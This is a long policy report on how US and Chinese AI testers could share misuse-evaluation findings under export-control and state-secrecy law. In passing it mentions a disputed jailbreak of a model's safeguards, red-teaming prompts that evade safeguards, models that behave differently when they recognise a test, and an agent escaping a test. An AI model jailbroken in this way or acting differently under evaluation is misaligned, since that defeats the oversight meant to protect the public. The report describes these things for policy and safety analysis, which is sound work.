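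Anthropic received the order on the evening of Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that a named export needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that these letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and that BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, published in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

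The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. Taken literally, the order also shut out UK AISI's foreign testers, although Britain is CAISI's closest testing partner.

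The dispute behind the letter was about a misuse finding. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon operable. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and other public models could also find them. If an American company and its own government can disagree this much about one test, a short verdict sent to Beijing could cause at least as much confusion.

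Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits poorly with an order that covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown calls that reach unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties questioned the first ground in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had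 followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for new controls on emerging technology, and whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to the organisations named in an annex or to their foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these organisations were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again, but the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

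Lutnick explained a little more in his second letter than in his first. The department had examined the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

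Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Accounts differ on whether the government also lifted its restriction on Mythos 5. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that by mid-July it had lifted the restriction on only one of the two models. But Anthropic announced on 30 June, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces, that the department had lifted export controls on both. Bove also reports that both models were available again to their respective users.

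Anthropic's notice is the better evidence, because the company received the decision directly. The June controls on Mythos 5 therefore appear to have ended on 30 June. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected users, as it had been before the order, which may be why some people thought the export control was still in force. As far as these accounts show, Lutnick or a successor could send another letter.

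### The end of the control on model weights

Export controls suit a model's parameters, or weights, better than its answers, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control list entry for model weights. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It did not cover open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

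The entry for weights, numbered 4E091, never had much practical effect. Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, according to GAO, Congress's auditing office. That month the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that nobody had ever enforced it. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms.

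Even after the change, export controls may apply when an American company sends the weights of a secret model to Beijing. Weights may still count as technology or software under the general definitions, and BIS can send an is-informed letter about a particular model. The change matters less to testers than it seems, because hardly any exchange of findings would include weights.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the same rule's limits on overseas data centres as a significant departure from BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR. The limits concern access to chips, but they suggest that BIS is now more willing to control what people do over the internet.

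### Is answering a prompt an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt from someone in Shanghai does not release an American model's technology. In 2016 BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A chatbot user sees the model's answers but not its design, source code or weights.

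BIS's earlier advice supports this view. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when the June letter arrived. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, but the bill had not become law by mid-November. Congress would have had little reason to consider the bill if BIS already had that power.

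The government could reply that distillation lets a user reconstruct much of a model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule exempts even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. The comparison is persuasive for a single user with a few questions, but weaker for a company that sends millions of requests, as American agencies accuse several Chinese developers of doing. Even so, that would be a reason to control bulk access, not every prompt.

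A narrower argument works better for the government. Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers may themselves be technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop equipment or software for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the answer, so release is not in doubt. The objection in the Harvard essay is that the June letter targeted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or the controlled items they would help someone develop. The letter also could not have listed answers that the models had not yet written.

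This narrower argument matters a great deal for misuse testing. An ordinary user asking for help with a spreadsheet is unlikely to receive controlled technology, but a cyber tester deliberately asks for the most dangerous answers a model can give, often with the safeguards off. Answers to testers are therefore among the most likely to count as exports, even if BIS's old advice still protects everyone else.

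The government might also try to use Treasury Department sanctions, which already cover some cloud services in Russia's case. But Treasury's powers come from a different statute, which protects "informational materials" from control, and a test report or a model's answer could arguably qualify. The Harvard essay describes this legal route as even weaker than the EAR.

A court could have settled part of the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Only a week later, Anthropic received notice that the controls had been lifted, which left Legion with much less to contest.

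### Four exchanges

The answers below assume that nobody has sent an is-informed letter about the model and that none of the information is classified. Secrecy rules or China's laws on what its testers may send or receive can still block an exchange that the EAR allow.

| Exchange | Is it an export under the EAR? | Would it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A published report with overall scores | No | No |
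| An unpublished testing method sent to Shanghai | Yes, if it contains technology or software and the sender plans to keep it private | Probably not for a general method; possibly for a controlled one |
| A conversation with a Chinese colleague in California | Only if the colleague is a foreign person and learns technology or source code | Usually not, for general testing methods |
| Query access for a Chinese tester | Probably not for ordinary use; unclear with safeguards off | Possibly, if the answers contain controlled technology |

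The published report is safe to share because its scores are unlikely to be technology under the EAR, and publication would take them outside the EAR even if they were. An American tester can email a copy to Shanghai or present it at an open conference in Beijing. Follow-up questions need more care. If a Chinese reader asks about a detail of the scaffold that the report left out, the answer is a new exchange, and the exclusion for the published report does not cover it.

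Whether sending an unpublished method counts as an export depends largely on what the sender plans to publish. Suppose an American tester sends a draft paper on eliciting cyber capabilities to a co-author at Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the tester intends to publish everything in the draft, it is outside the EAR. If the tester plans to publish a shortened version and sends the full method privately, the part that won't be published is an export to the extent that it contains technology.

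That doesn't settle whether the sender needs a licence. Sharing general advice about how many attempts to allow or how to check the grading probably wouldn't require one, unless the laboratory or one of its owners is on a restricted list. Sharing a scaffold built specifically to produce working exploits is much more likely to require one. Encrypting the file doesn't remove the requirement, because if the technology needs a licence, the sender needs a comparable one before giving the recipient the key.

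In the California conversation, the colleague's immigration status matters more than where the colleague was born. A Chinese citizen with a US green card is not a foreign person for this purpose. If the colleague is visiting on a temporary visa, the two can discuss published reports, scores and any advice too general to count as technology. The American should not explain how to develop a controlled tool or show unpublished source code for one. The same limits apply if the two talk by video call while the colleague is in Shanghai, although sharing the controlled material would then be an ordinary export.

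Letting a Chinese tester query a model is the hardest case. On BIS's traditional view, a tester who buys the same access as any other customer is probably not receiving an export. Private access with the safeguards switched off is different, because the tester would be trying to get the answers most likely to count as technology. An American company should get a ruling from BIS before giving that kind of access. The company could also run the tester's questions itself and send back only the scores.

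### Do the rules discourage lawful exchanges?

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid something lawful because they aren't sure what the law prohibits and fear the penalty for breaking it. For example, a tester might avoid all conversations with Chinese colleagues because part of one could be a deemed export.

The risk is plausible because the regulations are long, the penalties can be criminal, and a single technical discussion can mix published facts with private methods. After the June letter, companies also could not be sure whether BIS still stood by its advice on remote access. Mayer Brown warned that any company selling AI-driven cyber tools could face the same treatment if BIS extended its reasoning. The four members of Congress complained that developers had no clear criteria for judging whether their own models might be next.

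The rules can stop more than the government intended. Lutnick restricted access for foreign nationals, but American customers lost both models too. However, Anthropic shut everyone out mainly because it could not separate its users by nationality in time, which is a technical problem more than a sign of fear.

The advice lawyers gave afterwards is better evidence of caution. Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider identifying which foreign nationals could use the two models, directly or through other software. It also urged them to re-examine their controls for every frontier model, in case the government restricted others. A testing organisation that followed this advice might limit what its foreign staff could see, even if no current order required it to. But the advice was for businesses that use AI, and it doesn't show that any tester cancelled an exchange with China.

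BIS could reduce the uncertainty with fairly little effort by publishing examples for AI testers. It already publishes examples about published information and fundamental research in general. Meanwhile, a tester can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a particular item or activity. That is practical for a document planned for next month, but not for a question that comes up during a meeting.

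## What do secrecy rules and clearances stop testers from saying?

Secrecy law may forbid a tester to disclose a finding that export rules allow the tester to send. In the United States, secrecy mainly affects tests that the government runs, controls or supplies with intelligence. The reach of China's rules is harder to judge because officials decide what is secret using lists that they show only to the people concerned.

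### How a test becomes classified

Executive Order 13526, from 2009, contains most of the American secrecy rules. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if its disclosure could damage national security. They may classify it as Top Secret, the highest level, only if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". These rules usually don't cover a company's tests of its own model.

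A test can become classified because of the information used to write it. Suppose an intelligence report reveals that a terrorist group keeps failing at one laboratory step, and CAISI's testers write 20 questions about that step. The questions would take on the report's classification, because anyone who read them could work out what the intelligence agency knew.

The agency that runs the test can matter just as much. If the NSA tested a model with its own hacking tools, the transcripts could show how the agency breaks into networks. Similarly, Asia Society says a new American cyber benchmark is secret because publishing its thresholds could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive operations.

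Officials can also classify a collection of facts that are harmless on their own if together they reveal something new. Suppose the simulated network in the invented cyber test copies a real water company's network. The company's engineers know the layout, and CAISI has published the model's scores by category. A document that combined the layout with the scores would show which parts of a real attack on that company the model could already carry out.

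Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists, even when a private researcher creates it, unless the government declassifies it. Biology and cybersecurity have no equivalent law, so private testers can publish findings in those fields that they could not publish about nuclear weapons.

### Security agencies in American testing

CAISI is a civilian body, but the testing agreements it announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Before the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

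The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. In mid-2026, Asia Society described this testing as ongoing and knew of no other part of the government that regularly ran classified tests of advanced models.

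Some of the NNSA's work has reached people without clearances. The agency and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. According to Anthropic, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's engineers could see, and they built the classifier from that list without the full results of the secret tests. Other developers can learn the method through the Frontier Model Forum.

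Cyber testing is also moving toward classification. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, orders a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, helps design the process but is not on the list of those the director must consult about a designation.

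Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for sharing them with other governments. The agencies had 60 days to set this up, and Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finalised the framework. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

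The order affected CAISI's public work almost at once. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented the order, and to take down its May announcement. The trade press had already covered the agreements in detail, including in Edwards (2026), *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, so removing the announcement could not make them secret again.

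CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the pause was either short or incomplete. Because both models are Chinese, the reports don't show that CAISI could still publish a full assessment of an unreleased American model. Analysts quoted by Hindustan Times expected less sharing if security agencies gained more control.

A secret threshold complicates an exchange with China. If Washington told Beijing that a model was a "covered frontier model", Chinese testers would not know what the model had done to receive that label. Explaining the threshold would reveal the information that Washington classified the benchmark to protect.

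### What a clearance requires

A clearance is the government's permission to see classified information up to a certain level. The holder also needs a work-related reason to see each item. Before getting access, the holder signs an agreement not to disclose classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it, and this duty lasts for life. Holders who are unsure whether something is classified must ask before they mention it. Information stays classified even if a newspaper publishes a leak of it, so the duty still applies.

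People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit for prepublication review any books, articles or talks that touch on their work. Even if the reviewer is only looking for secrets, the delay can make it hard to answer a Chinese colleague's technical question while the answer is still useful.

Under rules in force since 2017, US clearance holders must report close or continuing personal relationships with foreigners and get approval for private trips abroad. They must also report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They usually don't have to report a short professional conversation at a conference, although some agencies have stricter rules. It can be hard to tell whether talking to a Chinese cyber tester counts as contact with an intelligence service, because China's Ministry of State Security has links to several Chinese bodies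 that handle vulnerabilities.

As a result, the people who know most about the dangers are often the least free to discuss them. Suppose a Chinese researcher says over dinner that American models can probably now help with a certain laboratory problem. An American academic who has read only public papers can agree, disagree or speculate. A cleared tester who has seen the classified result can't safely do any of these, because even a correction could confirm the result.

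A cleared tester may still discuss published scores, grading methods and other unclassified matters with Chinese experts. But Asia Society observes that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at conferences that both attended. It also doubts that the NSA should take part in the first stages of the official dialogue, because it is a core intelligence agency. That leaves the discussion to academics, who may never have seen the classified results, and former officials, who are still bound by their secrecy agreements.

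### Releasing a sanitised version

The US government can share part of what it knows with a foreign government. Foreign disclosure officers weigh the benefit to the United States against what the information would reveal, and consider whether the recipient would protect it. The United States normally shares classified material only with governments that have agreed to protect it. It has no general agreement of this kind with China, so a finding meant for China would in practice have to be unclassified.

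Intelligence agencies already write reports with a full text followed by a shorter version, which leaves out sources and methods so that more people may read it. For the invented cyber test, the full report might state that an unreleased model completed all 20 steps in two of ten attempts on a copy of a named company's network. The version for Beijing might state only that some advanced models can now attack a small company's network without human help, and that defenders should prepare.

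The second version protects the secrets but removes nearly everything Chinese testers would need to check the claim. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. President Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as provocative, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. The case shows that Washington can pass a sanitised warning to a rival, but the rival may not believe it.

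### China's State Secrets Law

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the new version took effect on 1 May. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that vitally affects national security and interests and that only a limited number of people may know for a certain time. The law's categories of secrets include science and technology. Like the United States, China has three levels of secrecy, based on how much harm a leak would do. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a comparison of the old and new texts, lists the normal time limits for these levels as 30, 20 and 10 years.

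Several Chinese secrecy provisions resemble American ones. A document based on a secret takes the secret's classification. Government bodies must review information before they publish it and safeguard data that become secret when combined. Staff with access to secrets need approval to go abroad. For a period after they leave the job, they can't travel abroad or take certain work, as Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* also explains.

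A Chinese testing body that is unsure about a result has good reason to keep it secret. If it thinks only a higher authority may classify the result, Article 17 requires it to protect the result first and then ask. Officials can be disciplined for failing to classify something that should be secret or for classifying something that shouldn't be, but in either case only if the consequences are serious. Under China's 2025 rules on designating secrets, however, officials are supposed to classify precisely and as little as possible.

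The law still allows some sharing. If a government body decides that its work requires it to publish something it had kept secret, the official publication itself ends the secrecy. A body can also give a state secret to a foreign organisation if it follows the relevant state rules. The 2010 version of the law required approval by the competent authority and a confidentiality agreement. The 2024 version leaves the conditions to other rules, so a foreign tester can't learn them from the law itself.

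### Work secrets

Article 64 covers "work secrets", which arise in the work of government bodies and organisations that handle state secrets. These are not state secrets themselves, but disclosing them would have "certain adverse effects". Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* notes that the idea was already in the Civil Servant Law of 2005 and that the rules mainly target government bodies, not businesses or the public.

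An earlier draft of the article covered only information whose disclosure would hinder a body's normal work or harm national security or the public interest. The final text dropped those conditions and left the details to separate rules. An unpublished CAICT benchmark showing that a leading Chinese model had weak safeguards could easily be covered, since it might embarrass the developer or the ministry. Concordia AI is less likely to be affected unless it works with a government body's information.

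American agencies have a similar label, "controlled unclassified information", for material that isn't classified but still needs protection. An official in either country may therefore refuse to share a finding that contains no state secret.

### Data, espionage and technology laws

Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* advises foreign companies to consider the State Secrets Law together with the Data Security Law and the Counter-Espionage Law.

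China's 2021 Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval, but CAISI is neither. The stricter limits on "important data" are more relevant, because exporting it requires a government security assessment. Rules from 2024 made compliance easier. A company doesn't have to treat data as important until the authorities notify it or publicly announce that the data is important, and ordinary data from academic cooperation needs no assessment. Under these rules, testers could probably send CAISI a table of benchmark scores, but they might not be able to send a cyber range copied from a Chinese power company's network.

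The Counter-Espionage Law is more worrying for an individual tester. A revision in force since July 2023 extended it beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents and data that concern national security and interests. The law punishes people who provide such material illegally, but doesn't clearly define which documents and data count. A Chinese tester who sent CAISI an unpublished transcript might fear an investigation even if they had broken no secrecy rule.

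China also restricts exports of certain technologies, including through technical cooperation. In 2020 it added techniques for finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code to the list of technologies that need a licence. A scaffold built to find flaws could fall under that entry, and under the American rules on exports and deemed exports, but a score probably wouldn't. If the test uncovered a new flaw, China's vulnerability rules would separately forbid the tester from telling CAISI about it.

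### Travel limits on AI staff

Face-to-face meetings are becoming harder to arrange. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing strategically important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that China had long applied such limits to academics and state employees, but that applying them to private AI companies was new. It was not clear which jobs or ranks the new limits covered.

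The evidence comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). A second Bloomberg report, published in The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), said in September that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The industry ministry did not respond to questions.

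Published Chinese rules support the general picture. Investment rules in force since 1 July restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Since 15 September, the authorities have also been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens endanger "industrial or technological security" or break technology export rules. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define such activities vaguely, and that outsiders will understand the rules only once there are cases.

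No report mentions a safety tester who was refused permission to travel. But the people who know most about a Chinese model's private test results work for its developer, and they are the most likely to need approval to travel. American experts may have to go to China to meet them, and those with clearances need permission for the trip.

### The weapons laboratories' exchange

American and Chinese scientists with far more dangerous secrets have worked together before. In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, began an exchange with Chinese institutes, including the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to guard and count nuclear material, control exports and verify a ban on nuclear tests, but they were not allowed to discuss weapon design. In 1998 they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear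 material at an institute in Beijing.

The exchange covered methods of protection, which each side wanted the other to have. Neither side had to reveal how well its weapons worked. The closest equivalent for AI testers would be to compare ways to secure test questions or check grading, without exchanging the results.

The programme stopped in 1999 amid accusations of spying. In a report that May, a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads and on the neutron bomb. The committee also accused Chinese scientists of using contacts between the laboratories to draw out information, for instance by showing that they already knew part of an answer in the hope that an American would supply the rest. It called this "elicitation", but AI testers use the word in a different sense.

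In December 1999 a group of scholars at Stanford University called the Cox report's language inflammatory and argued that some important facts were wrong and some conclusions unwarranted. Their editor, Michael May, had once directed Livermore, so he was not a neutral judge of accusations against the laboratories. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, replied with a list of 50 errors he said he had found in the Stanford essays.

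The American intelligence agencies took a view between these positions. They concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. But they also credited China's own research, published information and contacts with scientists, and could not tell how much each had contributed. They saw no sign that the spying had yet changed China's deployed nuclear forces.

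This does not settle whether the exchange was worthwhile. Most of the alleged thefts did not depend on it, and some involved information China had allegedly obtained before it began. But the worry about conversations was reasonable, since a scientist can reveal a secret without handing over a document. AI testers could reduce that danger by agreeing on subjects in advance and keeping a record of what each side says. The record would also help them answer later accusations, though it might not save their exchange if the political mood changed as sharply as it did in 1999.

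### The 2024 science agreement

The two countries have cooperated in science under a government agreement since 1979. It lapsed in August 2024 while they negotiated new terms, and on 13 December they signed a protocol that extended it for five years. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies, and it adds protections for researchers' safety and requirements for sharing data fairly. The State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which the US government considers to include AI.

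CAISI therefore can't easily use the agreement as a framework for joint tests of advanced models. The change doesn't forbid such tests, and universities and companies can still cooperate without the agreement. But officials who want an exchange would have to negotiate separate terms on who owns the data and who may publish them, perhaps through the new AI dialogue.

### Which layers secrecy blocks

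The table applies both countries' rules to the six layers of a finding. It covers tests run by a government body, because private testers without access to secrets usually have more freedom.

| Layer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a threshold | Blocked if the threshold is classified, as in the new cyber process | Needs review before publication; may be a work secret until then |
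| Aggregate score | Open for most public benchmarks; blocked for the classified one | Needs review; may be a work secret |
| Score by category | Blocked if it reveals intelligence or a real network's weaknesses | Blocked if the combined data amount to a state secret |
| Description of the method | Open for routine methods; blocked for an intelligence agency's tools | Open for routine methods after review; techniques for finding flaws may need a licence |
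| Test questions | Blocked if testers wrote them from intelligence | Blocked if they draw on state secrets; may otherwise be work secrets |
| Full transcripts | Blocked if the test used classified tools or information | Blocked if they contain state secrets or new software flaws |

Secrecy doesn't always follow the order of the layers. In the new American cyber process, a one-line verdict may be classified while a long description of CAISI's routine methods is public. In China, a harmless score may stay private only because nobody is sure who can approve its release.

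## Which findings could be shared, and in what form?

Testers could realistically exchange seven kinds of information, listed here from least to most revealing: common terms, a threat taxonomy, descriptions of methods, harmless stand-in tasks, parallel runs of one public test, verdicts in broad bands, and warnings about a named open-weight model. For each one, a sender should ask whether it would help an attacker, what a rival could learn from it about the sender's models, whether both countries' laws allow sharing it, and whether the receiver could use it.

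### Common terms

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial Track II dialogue on AI since October 2019. The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, and each side had produced three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

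The two teams write parallel glossaries instead of a single agreed one, so that each can see what the other means. The American experts published the first part of Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each then defined nine of them.

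"Loss of control" shows why this helps. In the American glossary, it means that humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI and describes two senses. In the first, the system stops following its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to manage it. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test and its developer shuts it down within minutes. A Chinese official might call that a loss of control in the first sense, while an American might say that the developer never lost control. The staff of an incident channel would need to know about this difference before the first alert.

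Other definitions are poorly suited to misuse testing. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, 20% is about 68 million people, so an outbreak that killed a million Americans could fall well short of the threshold. The glossary also defines dual-use technology by its civil and military uses, which leaves out use by terrorists, and it has no entry for uplift or elicitation. Testers would have to add a dozen or so terms.

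### A taxonomy of misuse by nonstate actors

In January 2026 the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published four signed essays on misuse by nonstate actors, two by American members and two by Chinese members. The essays express individual views, not a consensus. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* lists seven kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, deepfakes and misinformation, phishing, biological and chemical weapons, collecting data on targets, planning attacks, and autonomous weapons.

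Qi Haotian, a Chinese member, replies that the danger comes from a combination of factors. He names five:

- how much AI adds to the attacker's own skills
- how far and how fast the harm can spread
- how hard it is to trace
- whether AI combines with another sensitive field, such as biology
- how weak law enforcement and oversight are

Testers couldn't use Chan's list as it stands, because the categories overlap. Phishing is often the first step of a cyberattack, and planning can be part of any of the others. Qi's factors help rank dangers, but a test of a model can measure only the first and part of the second. Each entry in a working taxonomy would need to name an attacker, a target and a harmful step, such as "a novice, a small company's network, moving from one machine to another". The taxonomy should cover both novices and well-resourced groups.

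As with scores by category, the hazard depends on how narrow the steps are. The two sides could keep to the level of detail that both already use in public. The Chinese side could start from Tsinghua CISS's *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026).

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that misuse by nonstate actors may be the most promising first subject for the official dialogue. She suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, which could use the entries of a taxonomy. She also argues that the main obstacles are political, because experts already discuss many of these issues. She is probably right about terms and broad categories, but better political relations would not make it safe to share a new elicitation method.

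### The biosecurity talks

Biologists have their own unofficial channels. In July 2019, Johns Hopkins University and Tianjin University held a symposium in Washington. About 100 American and Chinese experts and officials discussed how to oversee advanced life sciences, according to CGTN's *U.S., Chinese scientists call for collaboration to ensure biosafety, biosecurity* (2019).

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) run a separate Track II dialogue on biosecurity. NTI reports that experts spent part of a virtual meeting in April 2024 defining key terms. After the experts met in Beijing in November 2025, the two organisations issued the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which lists seven priorities. It calls for joint international efforts to assess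 biological risks, including those from AI, and for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. It does not mention exchanging test results, and it binds neither government.

NTI and Concordia AI have launched a newer working group that deals more directly with testing. It focuses on biological evaluations, with technical advice from SecureBio and experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI says the group will write shared terminology and a minimum standard for reporting results, and will work out when results from different tests are comparable. It plans to publish this work, so official testers in both countries could use it without negotiating. Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University and Brian Tse of Concordia are both listed as members of NTI's wider *AIxBio Global Forum*, which convenes the group.

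### Methods and stand-in tasks

Testers have already published many of their routine methods. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance on matters such as setting a test's objectives and choosing evaluations. The network has ten members, including the United States but not China, according to UK AISI. Chinese testers can read the guidance but did not help to write it, which is close to Cai Cuihong's complaint. CAISI could invite comments on it from Zhou Bowen's standards group with very little effort.

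For biological tests, the two countries could use the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues have already proposed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default so that readers can judge a test's limits and other testers can repeat it. American export rules don't cover published methods, so testers could publish a routine method first and then discuss it with their counterparts.

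In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest exchanging the best ways to red-team models for biological and chemical weapons risks. A safe exchange would cover what expertise the red team needs and how much time to give it. Testers should not share the prompts that got past the safeguards.

Another possible subject is how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at a Brookings event in October (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). This is a particularly good candidate because Chinese testers have the problem too, and solving it would make tests more accurate without making the models much stronger. Concordia found that DeepSeek's model often detected tests.

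Biological trials already use harmless stand-in tasks in place of dangerous ones. To design one, testers list the skills the dangerous task requires and look for a safe task that requires as many of them as possible. They should then check that people who do well at the safe task also do well at the dangerous one, but in biology they usually can't. Hong and colleagues used five stand-in tasks in their trial and published the pass marks. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the trial with local volunteers and Chinese models to find out whether novices fail at the same steps.

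In cyber, a stand-in could be a simulated network that runs invented software. Sending this network is riskier than sending a biological stand-in, because a developer could train a model on it. The two sides could instead exchange a specification, such as "20 steps in four stages, with no defenders", and each build its own network.

### Parallel runs and broad bands

In a parallel run, each side gives the same public test to its own models and tells the other the scores. Neither side sees the other's transcripts or has access to its models. This approach also suits Qi's advice to build confidence through small, well-defined steps. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, goes further and proposes joint red-team exercises that would need "only technical competence and coordination". That seems too optimistic, because both teams would see the same transcripts and each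 would have to trust the other not to misuse them.

A parallel run on released models reveals little, especially if both sides already have the test, as they do with Cybench. Running it on unreleased models would reveal how far ahead the leader is.

Reporting scores in bands partly hides how fast a country's models are improving. Suppose testers report only whether a model scores more than ten points below practising biologists, within ten points of them, or more than ten points above them. The middle band is 20 points wide, so if a country's best models gain two points a month, they take ten months to cross it. During that time, the other country learns only that they are still in the band. If it received exact scores every six months, it would see a rise of 12 points each time.

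Bands also hide differences between models. A model near the top of the middle band may be much closer to being dangerous than one near the bottom, but both get the same report.

### Warnings about a named open-weight model

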